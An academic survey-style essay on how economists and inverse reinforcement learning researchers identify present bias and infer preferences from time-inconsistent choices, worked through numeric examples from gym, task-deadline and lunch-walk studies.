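When the choice problem has no last period, Abbring and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists, but not that it is unique. They consider only plans in which each self's choice depends on the current state and shocks, and show that at least one set of choice probabilities is a best response to itself. This restriction excludes personal rules that depend on past behaviour, such as never smoking for fear of a relapse.

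Multiple equilibria do not prevent the observer from finding β and δ if everyone in the data follows the same one. Sophisticated people predict their later choices correctly, so the observer can use the observed choice probabilities as their expectations without knowing why that equilibrium arose.

The method can fail if people with the same preferences follow different equilibria. Suppose that in some state half of them enrol in a class 20 per cent of the time and the other half 80 per cent of the time. The overall rate is 50 per cent, so the observer would calculate that having the choice is worth 0.69. The correct values are 0.22 for the first group and 1.61 for the second, which average 0.92. The observer might notice the problem in records that follow individuals, because a person's past choices would help predict their next one even given the current state. The observer could then try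 to separate the groups and analyse them separately.

If there is no last period, an observer who has found β and δ may still be unable to predict how people will respond to a new policy. The existing choice probabilities show which equilibrium people follow now, but the policy changes the game, and the new game may have several equilibria.

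## Data that can separate present bias from its rivals

The econometric models recover β by assuming a distribution for people's unobserved costs. To avoid this assumption, an observer can collect other kinds of data, such as choices under several deadlines, choices made in advance, people's predictions of their own behaviour and the prices they put on a task.

### Several deadlines for the same person

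In the earlier example, a task costs 10 units of effort plus 1 for each day of delay, and the person is sophisticated with δ = 1. Suppose an experimenter gives this person the task four times, with a different deadline each time. A whole number of cycles must fit between the completion date and the deadline, which leaves these possibilities:

| Deadline | Completion | Possible cycle lengths in days |
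|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 4 | 4, 8, 16 |
| Day 21 | Day 1 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 20 |
| Day 22 | Day 2 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 20 |
| Day 23 | Day 3 | 4, 5, 10, 20 |

Only a four-day cycle appears in every row, so β lies between 0.714 and 0.769. The first row and any one of the others would have been enough to establish this, but the last three rows together would not, because they all allow cycles of 4, 5, 10 and 20 days.

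Everyone in this range follows the same four-day cycle, so further deadlines cannot narrow it, but a smaller daily charge can. If each day of delay adds only 0.1, a person with β = 0.75 follows a 34-day cycle, which requires a β between 0.746 and 0.752.

Changing the deadline reveals much less about naive people. They finish on the last day whatever the deadline, which shows only that β is below 0.91. The experimenter should instead raise the daily charge until they stop putting the task off. A naive person with β = 0.75 does the task at once when the charge exceeds 3.33, because waiting a day then costs more than 0.75 × 13.33 = 10, the cost of doing it now.

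As with a single deadline, these inferences require the observer to know the costs. They also require that the person believes each deadline and that the person's preferences and costs stay the same throughout. Practice may change the costs by making the fourth task easier than the first.

If costs vary from day to day and only the person sees them, as in Heidhues and Strack's model, changing the deadline does not help separate present bias from its rivals. In that model, the value of waiting depends only on how many days are left. Someone with a 20-day deadline therefore has the same completion rates as someone with a 23-day deadline has over the last 20 days, so the shorter record adds no information.

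### What a person would pay to escape the task

Heidhues and Strack show that an observer can learn more by also measuring the continuation value directly. This means finding out what a person would pay at the end of each day to have someone else immediately do a chore, such as a tax return, or to keep the chance of doing a pleasant task.

These prices help separate two reasons for waiting. If someone is waiting for an easier day, the task's difficulty must vary a lot from day to day, and their continuation value falls sharply as the remaining chances run out. A present-biased person may wait even if every day is much the same, so their continuation value can change more slowly.

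The earlier two-day task shows how the prices can rule out time consistency. The completion rates were 30 and 50 per cent, and the penalty on day 3 was 10. Suppose the person values a unit of effort at $1 and the penalty is an unpleasant afternoon. With β = 0.7 and δ = 1, the person would pay $7 to escape at the end of day 2 and $4.56 at the end of day 1.

The $7 implies that βδ is 0.7, so a time-consistent person would need a δ of 0.7. On day 1, this person would value the even chance of a penalty two days later at 0.49 × 0.5 × $10 = $2.45. The other $2.11 of the $4.56 would have to be the discounted expected cost of doing the task on day 2. Since the person does the task that day half the time and the cost has a weight of 0.7, the average cost when they do it would have to be about $6.02.

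But the completion rates rule out so high an average. The cost is below 4.56 on 30 per cent of days, because people do the task on day 1 at those costs. It is between 4.56 and 7 on another 20 per cent of days. The average over these days is therefore less than 5.54, so no time-consistent person fits the data. Repeating the calculation for other parameter values restricts δ to between 0.75 and 1, and β to between 0.70 and 0.93.

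This works only if the observer knows the penalty. If the penalty might be 7 rather than 10, a time-consistent person with δ = 1 fits both the completion rates and the prices.

Heidhues and Strack's fourth theorem gives the identified set for any number of days as a list of inequalities in β and δ. A pair (β, δ) satisfies them if some payoff distribution could produce both the completion rates and the continuation values. The theorem assumes that the person is sophisticated and values small sums of money in proportion to their size. It doesn't require comparing payments on different dates.

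The identified set can still be wide. Heidhues and Strack apply the theorem to a time-consistent person with δ = 1 whose payoffs follow a uniform distribution. With five days of data, an observer who knows that δ is 1 can conclude only that β is between 0.82 and 1.28. With twenty days, the observer can determine β almost exactly. But if the observer doesn't know δ, even twenty days of data cannot rule out a β of 0.84.

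### Choices made in advance and revised on the day

Another approach is to ask people to make the same choice twice. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) paid students at Berkeley $100 for completing a seven-week experiment. The students transcribed blurred Greek letters and cleared rows in Tetris. In week 1, they divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3. In week 2, they divided them again, just before starting work. They did this at several exchange rates, with each task in week 2 replacing between 0.5 and 1.5 tasks in week 3. The experimenters then selected one choice at random, and the student had to carry it out.

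In week 1, all the work was in the future, so present bias did not affect how a student divided it. In week 2, present bias made the later work seem less unpleasant. On average, the 80 students in the main analysis assigned 26.6 tasks to week 2 in advance, but only 24.1 on the day. Augenblick and colleagues estimated β at 0.89, along with how quickly extra tasks become more unpleasant. These estimates imply that someone who planned to do 25 tasks in each week would reduce the first 25 to about 21.5 when the day came.

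The same students also divided money between dates, and the estimate of β for money was 0.97 or 0.99, depending on which choices the analysis included. A student's β for work was almost uncorrelated with their β for money. This may be because people can shift money between dates outside the experiment by borrowing or saving, but cannot do the same with these tasks.

The students might also have revised their plans because they learned something between the two choices, such as how tired they would be on the day. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, use an invented dataset resembling the experiment to show how much this matters. People assign half the work to the first date in advance, but on the day they assign 45 per cent to it on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The table gives the β that would explain these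 choices under different assumptions about what people learned in between. The disutility of doing a share x of the work is proportional to x² or x³.

| What people learn before revising | β if cost is x² | β if cost is x³ |
|---|---|---|
| How hard work will be on each date | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Only how hard it will be on the later date | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Only how hard it is today | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| How hard it is today, which predicts an even larger change later | 1.53 | 8.17 |

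Researchers usually make the first assumption, which gives neither the highest nor the lowest estimate. Augenblick and colleagues had found that uncertainty about costs generally made people look less present-biased than they were. But Strack and Taubinsky point out that other kinds of uncertainty can bias the estimate in either direction.

Even a large shift in one direction need not be evidence of time inconsistency. In a 1998 experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen found that about half of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only 20 per cent did when the time came. Strack and Taubinsky reproduce these figures in a model where everyone is time-consistent. On 80 per cent of days, each person prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility. On the other 20 per cent, they feel so full that they prefer the healthy one by 5. Someone who doesn't know in advance how they will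 feel orders the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38 per cent of people don't know and the rest do, about half order the healthy snack in advance. On the day, everyone knows how they feel, and only 20 per cent choose it.

Strack and Taubinsky prove that choices of this kind rarely rule out time consistency. Suppose the options lie along a scale, such as the number of tasks to do today, and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Choices then rule out time consistency only if people prefer one option to another in advance but always prefer the second on the day. For example, someone who planned 25 tasks would have to choose fewer than 25 on the day, however they felt. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study that found such a pattern. They calculate that if both the effort required and the importance of later work can vary, Augenblick and colleagues'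 data fit any β from 0.66 to 1.12, even after excluding the most extreme 20 per cent of estimates for individual students.

Selecting one choice at random to count may also affect the results. Reddinger (2025) suggests that risk may reduce the appeal of immediate rewards more than that of later ones. If so, an experiment in which each choice probably won't count could underestimate present bias.

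### Measuring effort in later pay

Strack and Taubinsky also show how to fix the problem by measuring people's preferences in something whose value does not change between the two choices. Small amounts of money that arrive well after both choices are a good candidate.

Suppose someone demands $1, payable some weeks later, to do an unpleasant task next week. With β = 0.83, they would demand an average of $1/0.83 = $1.20 to do it today, because the effort is now immediate but the pay is still in the future. They would demand more on a bad day and less on a good one, but the $1 they accepted in advance already allowed for this variation, so a time-consistent person would still demand $1 on average when the day came.

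In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), 100 participants chose over seven weeks how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on future dates. They wanted to do 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks in the present than on any future date, and the resulting estimate of β was 0.83.

This is better evidence than a revised division of work, but it still depends on people correctly predicting how unpleasant the work will be on average. Someone who always underestimates this will also ask for too little in advance. Augenblick and Rabin found signs of a related mistake, *projection bias*, the tendency to assume that future feelings will resemble present ones. It changed the amount of work people wanted to do by 4 to 12 per cent, about as much as present bias did. Augenblick and colleagues had tried to limit this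 problem by making students do ten tasks of each kind before every decision, so that they were always about equally tired.

### Predictions and pay for later behaviour

Experimenters can measure β̂, the present bias people expect to have in future, by asking them to predict their own choices. A sophisticated person predicts that they will do less work on the day than they would now like, while a naive person predicts no difference. Augenblick and Rabin compared predictions with later choices and estimated that participants understood only 9 to 18 per cent of their present bias. With β = 0.83, that means a β̂ of about 0.97 to 0.98. Paying for accurate predictions gives people a reason to think carefully, but also a reason to make their predictions come true.

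Contracts that pay people according to their later behaviour can also reveal their expectations. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, used such contracts with 1,248 members of an American gym. They asked members how often they expected to go over the next four weeks at different rates of pay per visit, and how much each rate was worth to them. They then assigned rates at random to some members and recorded their visits.

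Suppose someone expects to go 8 times without pay, or 8.5 times if paid $1 a visit. If they are time-consistent, the offer is worth about $8.25 to them. They would get $8 for visits they would have made anyway and an average of 50 cents for extra visits. About half of that 50 cents would only make up for the effort of the extra visits, which were not quite worthwhile without pay.

A person who expects to skip visits they would now like to make has another reason to want the offer, because it will get them to the gym. Carrera and colleagues call the extra amount this person would pay the *behaviour change premium*. The premium depends on β̂ and on the later benefit of each visit, which they estimated at $9.66. If β̂ is 0.84, their formula gives a premium of 0.16 × (9.66 + 0.50) × 0.5 = $0.81, so the offer is worth $9.06.

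On average, members valued the contracts more than time-consistent people would have, which implied an average β̂ of 0.84. They also went to the gym less often than they had predicted, and the estimate of β was 0.55. In the simplest version of the model, these figures mean that a typical member would have to be paid about $5 a visit to go as often as they expected to go without payment.

With this method, the observer doesn't need to see the cost of each visit. The same costs affect how often people want to go, expect to go and actually go, so differences between the three can reveal β and β̂. But the method assumes that people know how likely different costs are. Members who forgot that they would be busy in the coming month would also overestimate their visits, and might look more naive than they were.

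### What demand for commitment reveals

In the β-δ model, paying to restrict one's later choices is a sign of present bias. But people who know they are present-biased may still not want the restriction on offer.

Heidhues and Strack prove that if each day's cost is unrelated to the last, even a sophisticated person with a very low β never wants a shorter deadline. In the two-day example, on the day before the task opens, the task weighs 4.56 on the present-biased person if the deadline is the first day, but only 3.61 if it is the second, because they have another chance of an easy day. Putting the task off too readily reduces the value of this extra chance but never makes it harmful.

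For the task that costs 10 every day, however, waiting never brings an easier day, and the person may want a much earlier deadline. Whether people want deadlines therefore depends on how costs change over time as well as on β. Many of Bisin and Hyndman's students set themselves deadlines, so the model with fresh costs each day cannot fit all of them.

Other forms of commitment are also less attractive when costs are uncertain. Carrera and colleagues consider one gym visit with a later benefit of b and a cost that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A present-biased person expects to go only if the cost is below β̂b. Committing to go helps them if the cost is between β̂b and b, but hurts them if it is above b. With b = 0.8 and β̂ = 0.8, the probability that commitment helps is 0.16 and the probability that it hurts is 0.20, so they would rather not commit.

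But people do accept commitment contracts. In the same study, members could choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym a set number of times in four weeks. The second option could never pay more, but 64 per cent chose it when the target was 8 visits, 49 per cent when it was 12 and 32 per cent when it was 16.

Carrera and colleagues also offered members $80 if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Present bias can't explain why anyone would want this, because it already makes people go too rarely. Yet between 27 and 34 per cent chose each of these contracts, and about half of those who committed to going more also committed to going less. Some may have misjudged what the contracts were worth, and others may have liked accepting offers.

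Such mistakes do not cancel out in a yes-or-no choice. If 5 per cent of people want a contract and everyone chooses wrongly 10 per cent of the time, 14 per cent will accept it. When people instead put a price on being paid per visit, their mistakes can cancel out, which is why Carrera and colleagues prefer the behaviour change premium.

They also told some members about their past attendance and warned them that people at this gym tend to overestimate how often they will go. This made members more aware of their bias, lowering the average β̂ from 0.86 to 0.78, but they accepted fewer contracts to go more often. Overall, accepting a contract had little connection with a member's β or β̂.

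Augenblick and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence for the usual interpretation. In week 4, the students could decide whether their advance choices or their choices on the day would be more likely to count. When neither option cost anything, 47 of the 80 favoured their advance choices. If everyone had chosen at random, 47 or more would have done so about 7 per cent of the time. But those 47 had been more present-biased in the first three weeks, with an estimated β of 0.84 compared with 0.97 for the others, and random choices would be unlikely to produce such a difference. However, hardly anyone would pay more than 25 cents for commitment.

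People who want commitment also may not know how much they need. In *When Commitment Fails*, low-income savers chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it, and 55 per cent broke the plan and lost money. They may have expected some present bias but underestimated it, and so set the penalty too low.

### Patient people with noisy forecasts

A lack of demand for commitment may mean that people are naive or that they have no present bias. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe people who care about the future as much as the present but cannot picture it clearly. Their estimates of future rewards are right on average but contain random error that grows with the delay. Because they know their estimates are unreliable, they move them towards the average value of rewards of that kind.

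If that average is zero and the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay, a reward t days away seems, on average, worth 1/(1 + αt) of its true value. Here α is the variance of the error at a one-day delay divided by the variance of rewards of that kind. This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function, even though the person does not discount at all.

With α = 1, the weights are the same as in the first example, so on Monday most people would plan to wait for Wednesday's 30, but on Tuesday most would take the 16. Gabaix and Laibson prove that an analyst who fitted a standard statistical model to such choices, even with unlimited data, would estimate a hyperbolic discount function and mistake it for a preference.

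These people may look present-biased even when an experimenter measures effort in later pay. If transcribing Greek letters is worse than most tasks, people will underestimate how bad it will be and ask for too little pay when they choose in advance. But their forecasts should improve with practice, whereas there is no reason for present bias to disappear. In Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, the students repeated the procedure in weeks 4 to 6. The reported averages imply that the gap between advance and immediate choices shrank from about 2.5 tasks to 0.7. This supports Gabaix and Laibson's explanation, although the two rounds also differed in the offer of commitment in week 4.

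Giving people time to think can also help distinguish the explanations. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Alex Imas, Michael Kuhn and Vera Mironova in which some participants had an hour to consider how to divide work between now and later. These participants chose more patiently than those who had to decide immediately. This could be because the extra time improved their forecasts, but a fixed β could not explain it.

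However, people with noisy forecasts would never pay to restrict their choices, because they expect to know more later. Augenblick and colleagues found that the more present-biased students were more likely to choose commitment, which is evidence that noisy forecasts aren't the whole explanation. Gabaix and Laibson themselves expect both present bias and noisy forecasts to affect choices.

### People whose patience varies

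A person's patience might also change at random. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) studies borrowers who draw a new discount factor each period. These borrowers are time-consistent because they plan what to do at each level of patience and then follow the plan.

In the first example, a naive person turned down 9 on Monday and then took the 16 on Tuesday. Suppose instead that a person's discount factor for the next day is 0.5 on half of all days and 1 on the rest, and that they know this. On an impatient Monday, they plan to take the 16 if Tuesday is also an impatient day, and to wait for the 30 otherwise. This plan is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 30) = 11.5, so they turn down the 9. If Tuesday is an impatient day, they take the 16, making the same choices as the naive person without any inconsistency or mistake.

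Repeated observation would distinguish the two, because this person waits for the 30 on half of all Tuesdays and the naive person never does. Their own predictions would also help, because this person correctly expects to wait half the time, while the naive person expects always to wait.

Measuring effort in later pay is less reliable here, because the value of later money changes between the two choices. Suppose a task costs 1 unit of effort. In advance, the person would do it for 1/0.75 = 1.33 in pay the day after the work. On the day, they demand 2 if they are impatient and 1 if they are patient, an average of 1.50. Dividing 1.33 by 1.50 gives an apparent β of 0.89, although they are time-consistent. But patience must vary a lot to create a large apparent bias. To produce Augenblick and Rabin's estimate of 0.83, the discount factor would have to alternate between 1 and about 0.42. If it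 varied only between 0.9 and 1, the apparent β would be above 0.99.

It is harder to rule out a person whose patience could vary but who misjudges how often it does. Chatterjee and Garrett consider borrowers who are always impatient but believe they will probably be patient next time. As this belief approaches certainty, they become identical to fully naive present-biased borrowers in the standard model, making the same choices and predictions and seeing no need for commitment.

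Yet the two descriptions lead to different judgments about the borrower's welfare. Economists who assume present bias usually judge outcomes by the person's long-run preferences and conclude that naive borrowers consume too early. Chatterjee and Garrett treat the borrower's impatience as a genuine preference and conclude that the same contracts often make people consume too late.

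## Learning a reward function from time-inconsistent people

Software meant to act on what people want often has to learn it from their behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses a record of what someone did in each situation to infer a *reward function*, which gives the immediate gain or loss from each action in each situation. The program assumes a behavioural model, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a *policy*, or plan for every situation, and searches for reward functions that would lead to the observed policy. Most programs assume *Boltzmann rationality*, under which people discount exponentially and choose better actions more often, but not always. With two actions, the log odds of choosing one are proportional to its advantage in value over the other, as in the econometric models with extreme value shocks. The ambiguity is also the same, and *Efficient Inference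 for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that the observer again needs an extra restriction, such as a fixed reward for one action in each situation.

### A walk to lunch

Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit will look, to a program of this kind, like someone who values smoking. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, therefore built hyperbolic discounting into the behavioural model. Their planner values an action that lies d steps ahead as

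reward/(1 + kd) + expected value of the next action, at delay d + 1.

The naive and sophisticated versions differ only in how they predict the next action. A naive planner expects the next self to discount rewards starting from delay d + 1, as today's self does, while a sophisticated planner expects it to start from delay 0, because the next step will be the present by then.

The main example is a walk to lunch past two branches of a doughnut shop and a vegetarian café. Suppose k = 1, a doughnut gives 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, and the café gives 3 on arrival and 9 a step later. The nearer doughnut shop is four steps away, the other is five and the café is seven. At the start, these options are worth 1.00, 0.81 and 1.38, so a naive person sets off for the café. One step from the second doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 3.00 and the café 2.55, so the naive person goes in. A sophisticated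 person foresees this and takes a nine-step detour that avoids both shops, if there is one, because reaching the café that way is worth 1.12, which is still more than the 1.00 for the nearer doughnut shop.

The naive route is informative because no consistent preference explains it. Someone who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer shop, and someone who wanted the café would have kept walking. From such routes, Evans and colleagues' program jointly infers how rewarding each restaurant is, how strongly the person discounts delayed rewards, how randomly they choose, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and which restaurants they believe are open. For the naive route, it finds that the person either chooses very randomly or is naive. If they are naive, they must prefer the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnut.

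The detour has more explanations. The person might have been avoiding temptation, or heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared the program with people who saw the same routes. The 120 people who knew that the walker was well informed and had previously favoured the café rated temptation as the best explanation of both routes. Other participants, who lacked that background, more often suggested false beliefs or a preference for one doughnut shop over the other. The program and the people gave the highest scores to the same three explanations.

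In a further test, the walker chose doughnuts at two lunches out of three. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, whereas a version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people, 54 per cent judged that the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split. These comparisons show that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that it can find anyone's true preferences, because the walker was fictional and had none to check against.

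### Three ways to plan a visit to the gym

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, ask what any program could learn from unlimited data. In their main example, a person can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, and exercise the next day, for a reward of −16. If they exercise, they get a reward of 30 the day after. At either step, they can go home instead, for a reward of 0. They discount a reward t days away by a factor of 1/(1 + t).

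Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home seems better. Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of policy:

- A **resolute** person keeps to the plan that looked best at the start, so they buy the membership and exercise.
- A **naive** person buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home.
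- A **sophisticated** person foresees this and never buys the membership.

Under exponential discounting, the three coincide. Skalse and Abate prove that all three exist for any discount function if the environment must end within a fixed time.

But there may be more than one sophisticated policy. In another example, a person can take a reward of 1/2 now or go on to a second choice, between 1 at once and 2 a step later. At the second choice, both options are worth 1, so a sophisticated person could take either. From the start, though, the 1 is worth 1/2 and the 2 is worth 2/3. If the person will take the 2, they should go on. If they will take the 1, they are indifferent, so taking the 1/2 is also sophisticated. Averaging these two policies gives one that is not sophisticated, because the person would sometimes take the 1/2 even though going on is worth 7/12.

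Skalse and Abate therefore select a *canonical* policy, which chooses evenly among actions of equal value. They prove that exactly one such policy exists. In the example, the person always goes on and then takes each option half the time. But the selection is sensitive to small changes. If the 2 were 2.01, the canonical policy would always take it, and the value of going on would jump from 0.58 to 0.67.

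Without a fixed time limit, there can be several sophisticated policies even when no options tie. In an example from Skalse and Abate's appendix, a person repeatedly chooses between a treat worth 1 and starting on a path that gives a reward of 100 after 29 steps. After a treat, the same choice almost always returns two steps later. Starting now is worth 3.33 and taking the treat every time is worth 3.01, so a person who expects to keep taking treats would rather start now. But taking one treat and starting at the next visit is worth about 4.1, so a person who expects to start next time would rather wait. Skalse and Abate conclude that every sophisticated policy here must be random. That is true of policies that are the same at every visit, but a non-random plan to start on every thirty-fourth visit is also an equilibrium, like the cycles in the task without a deadline.

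### Rewards that the same behaviour cannot separate

Skalse and Abate compare reward functions by adding Boltzmann noise to each kind of policy. The frequencies of a person's choices in each situation then reveal only the differences in value between the available actions. Two reward functions therefore lead to the same behaviour exactly when, in each situation, the value of every available action differs between them by the same amount. Theorem 6 proves this for sophisticated people, and Theorem 7 for naive people. For any reward function, there is always another that leads to the same behaviour.

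Suppose an observer watches many sophisticated people at the gym and knows that the membership costs 1 and that going home is worth 0. How often people exercise after buying shows that exercising is worth −1 to the self who has to do it. These two reward functions both fit, taking the log odds as equal to the difference in value:

| | Hard but worthwhile | Mildly unpleasant and useless |
|---|---|---|
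| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefit the next day | 30 | 0 |
| Value of exercising when at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Chance of buying | 27% | 27% |
| Chance of exercising after buying | 27% | 27% |
| Undiscounted total of buying and exercising | 13 | −2 |

People behave identically in both cases, but a helper trying to serve their long-run interests should get them to the gym in one case and keep them away in the other.

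This result depends on Skalse and Abate's assumption that sophisticated people foresee later temptations but not the randomness in their later choices. Evans and colleagues' planners foresee both, so they would allow for a 27 per cent chance of exercising after all. They would buy the membership 39 per cent of the time in one case and 24 per cent in the other, and an observer who knew its price could tell the cases apart.

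Theorems 8 and 9 concern an observer who learns a reward function from someone with one discount function and uses it to plan with another. Theorem 9 covers nearly every environment, since it requires only that some choice affects the chance of reaching a later situation where rewards are still to come. If the two discount functions give different weights to the next period, every reward function has an alternative that leads to the same behaviour under one discount function and different behaviour under the other. The two reward functions can also have different best plans for an exponential discounter. Theorem 8 requires only that the discount functions differ at some delay within the horizon, but it guarantees this ambiguity only in some environment.

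The proof of Theorem 9 adds an amount x to the reward for reaching a situation and subtracts x/D(1) from every reward on leaving it, so that the changes cancel once discounted. In the gym example, D(1) is 1/2, so if x is 20, the reward becomes 19 for buying the membership, −56 for exercising and −40 for going home from the gym. People who discount by 1/(1 + t) behave exactly as before, but the undiscounted total for buying the membership and exercising falls from 13 to −7.

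This ambiguity is not caused by present bias, since the theorem also applies when the observed person discounts exponentially by a factor of 0.5 a day and the helper plans with a factor of 0.99. In that case, the helper could avoid the problem by using the person's own discount function, which gives a consistent plan. A time-inconsistent person's discount function does not give a consistent plan, so the helper has a reason to use a different one.

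An observer with more information can reject some of the alternatives. For example, few people would believe that going home from the gym feels as bad as −40. Seeing the person in a second environment can also help. If the benefit arrived two days after exercising instead of one, the self at the gym would value exercising at −16 + 30/3 = −6 in the worthwhile case but still at −1 in the useless case. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that a reward learned by watching someone in sufficiently different environments can carry over to new ones even if it is not fully identified.

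### What the learner has to know already

Skalse and Abate assume the observer knows the discount function, the environment including its horizon, and which sophisticated policy people follow. They leave the effects of assuming the wrong discount function to later work. The task with a deadline shows how much each assumption can matter.

In the earlier example, a sophisticated person with β = 0.75 does the task on day 3 when the deadline is day 23. Suppose a program knows everything, including the charge of 1 for each day of delay, except that the task takes 10 units of effort. If the cycle is c days long, the effort is at least 3(c − 1) and less than 3c. Again, c must divide 20, the number of days between day 3 and the deadline.

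| Deadline the program assumes | Effort it infers |
|---|---|
| Day 20 | 48 to 51 |
| Day 21 | 6 to 9, 15 to 18, 24 to 27 or 51 to 54 |
| Day 22 | 54 to 57 |
| Day 23 (correct) | 9 to 15, 27 to 30 or 57 to 60 |

The true effort is in the set only if the program assumes the correct deadline. A program that assumes day 20 fits the observation perfectly but infers that the task is about five times as burdensome as it really is. If it could pay someone else to do the task, at a cost of 30 to the person, it would, even though the person could have done it for 10.

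A wrong discount function has a similar effect. If the program has the correct deadline but assumes a β of 0.9, it infers an effort of at least 27, because a less present-biased person would put off only a more unpleasant task.

Suppose there is no deadline and the person always follows the cycle that starts on day 1, but a program assumes the wrong equilibrium, in which every self acts with the same probability. The program estimates that probability as 1 and infers an effort of at most 3, because people in that equilibrium would sometimes put off anything harder.

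A program can allow for such errors by inferring the uncertain assumption as well. If it considers every deadline from day 20 to day 23, the possible efforts are 6 to 18, 24 to 30 and 48 to 60. This set is much larger, but it includes the right answer. Evans and colleagues' program already infers whether a walker thinks the noodle shop is open, and it could infer a belief about a deadline in the same way.

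Standard methods still assume more. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, presents inverse reinforcement learning with the discount factor and the workings of the environment known in advance. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also assumes a known horizon. Even then, an observer can choose almost any values for future situations and find a reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

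*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, 2024) relaxes another assumption by inferring how much computation people devote to a decision along with their goals. In chess, the inferred amounts correlated with players' skill. Looking only a few moves ahead has the same effect as a discount function that drops to zero after those moves, so inferring the amount of computation comes close to inferring a discount function.

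The person may also change while the program records their choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for imperfect decision makers assume a fixed policy, and studies people who are still learning. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, measured the same people repeatedly and found systematic changes in how they discounted.

### When the planning rule is unknown

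An observer who doesn't know how people plan faces a more basic problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the rule that turns rewards into behaviour a *planner*. They imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation and wants to separate the planner from the reward function. Any reward function can be made to fit by choosing a suitable planner. If someone declines a gym membership, all of these descriptions are possible:

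- They would benefit from exercise, but know that they would not go.
- They are rational, and get a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else.
- They always choose the worst option, and get −1 for whatever they do.
- They have no preferences and act by reflex.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this does not help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Once a program contains the person's policy, adding a planner and reward function like those in the last three descriptions takes only a few more instructions. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds very little, so we cannot even distinguish what someone wants from its opposite by choosing the simplest explanation.

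These proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the sensible description is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible description is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, because it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. They do not prove this conjecture, but they support it with evidence that people disagree about which choices are rational.

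The result is more general than Heidhues and Strack's theorem about completion times, which fixes the planner and lets costs vary. It also holds for experiments with several environments, because an arbitrary planner could behave differently in each. But people routinely judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share beliefs, not learned from behaviour alone, about which rewards and planners are plausible. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions*. The practical problem is therefore choosing which assumptions to build in.

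The most direct approach is to specify the planner, as Evans and colleagues did, but this works badly if the specification is wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A program that assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

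Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They trained a neural network to predict the routes of simulated walkers, including naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce each route. To avoid the degenerate solutions, they assumed that a walker plans the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the observer knows the rewards in some environments or that the walker is close to optimal.

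Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning. Better networks might reduce the loss. It is harder to know when people plan the same way across different kinds of choice. In Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, students' present bias for work was almost unrelated to their present bias for money.

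If the observer does know the planner, irrational behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases in small random environments and calculated exactly what an observer could infer from their choices. For every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses, there was at least one strength at which the reward was easier to infer from the biased person than from a rational one.

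In the gym example, a naive hyperbolic discounter reveals more than a patient, time-consistent person because the naive person's two decisions, whether to buy a membership and whether to exercise, weigh the same rewards differently. If the observer again knows the price of membership and that going home is worth 0, the patient person's choices reveal only that the values of exercising and its benefit total 14. The naive person's choice at the gym shows that the value of exercising plus half the value of the benefit is −1. Their decision to buy shows that half the value of exercising plus a third of the value of the benefit is 2. Together, these equations imply that exercising is worth −16 and its benefit is worth 30.

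A program that wrongly assumed patience would do badly with the same person. If it also had to infer the value of buying, it would conclude that they enjoy buying memberships and dislike using them. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, treating a person's systematic bias as random noise could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Modelling the right type of bias, with only a rough estimate of its strength, still gave better results than assuming noise.

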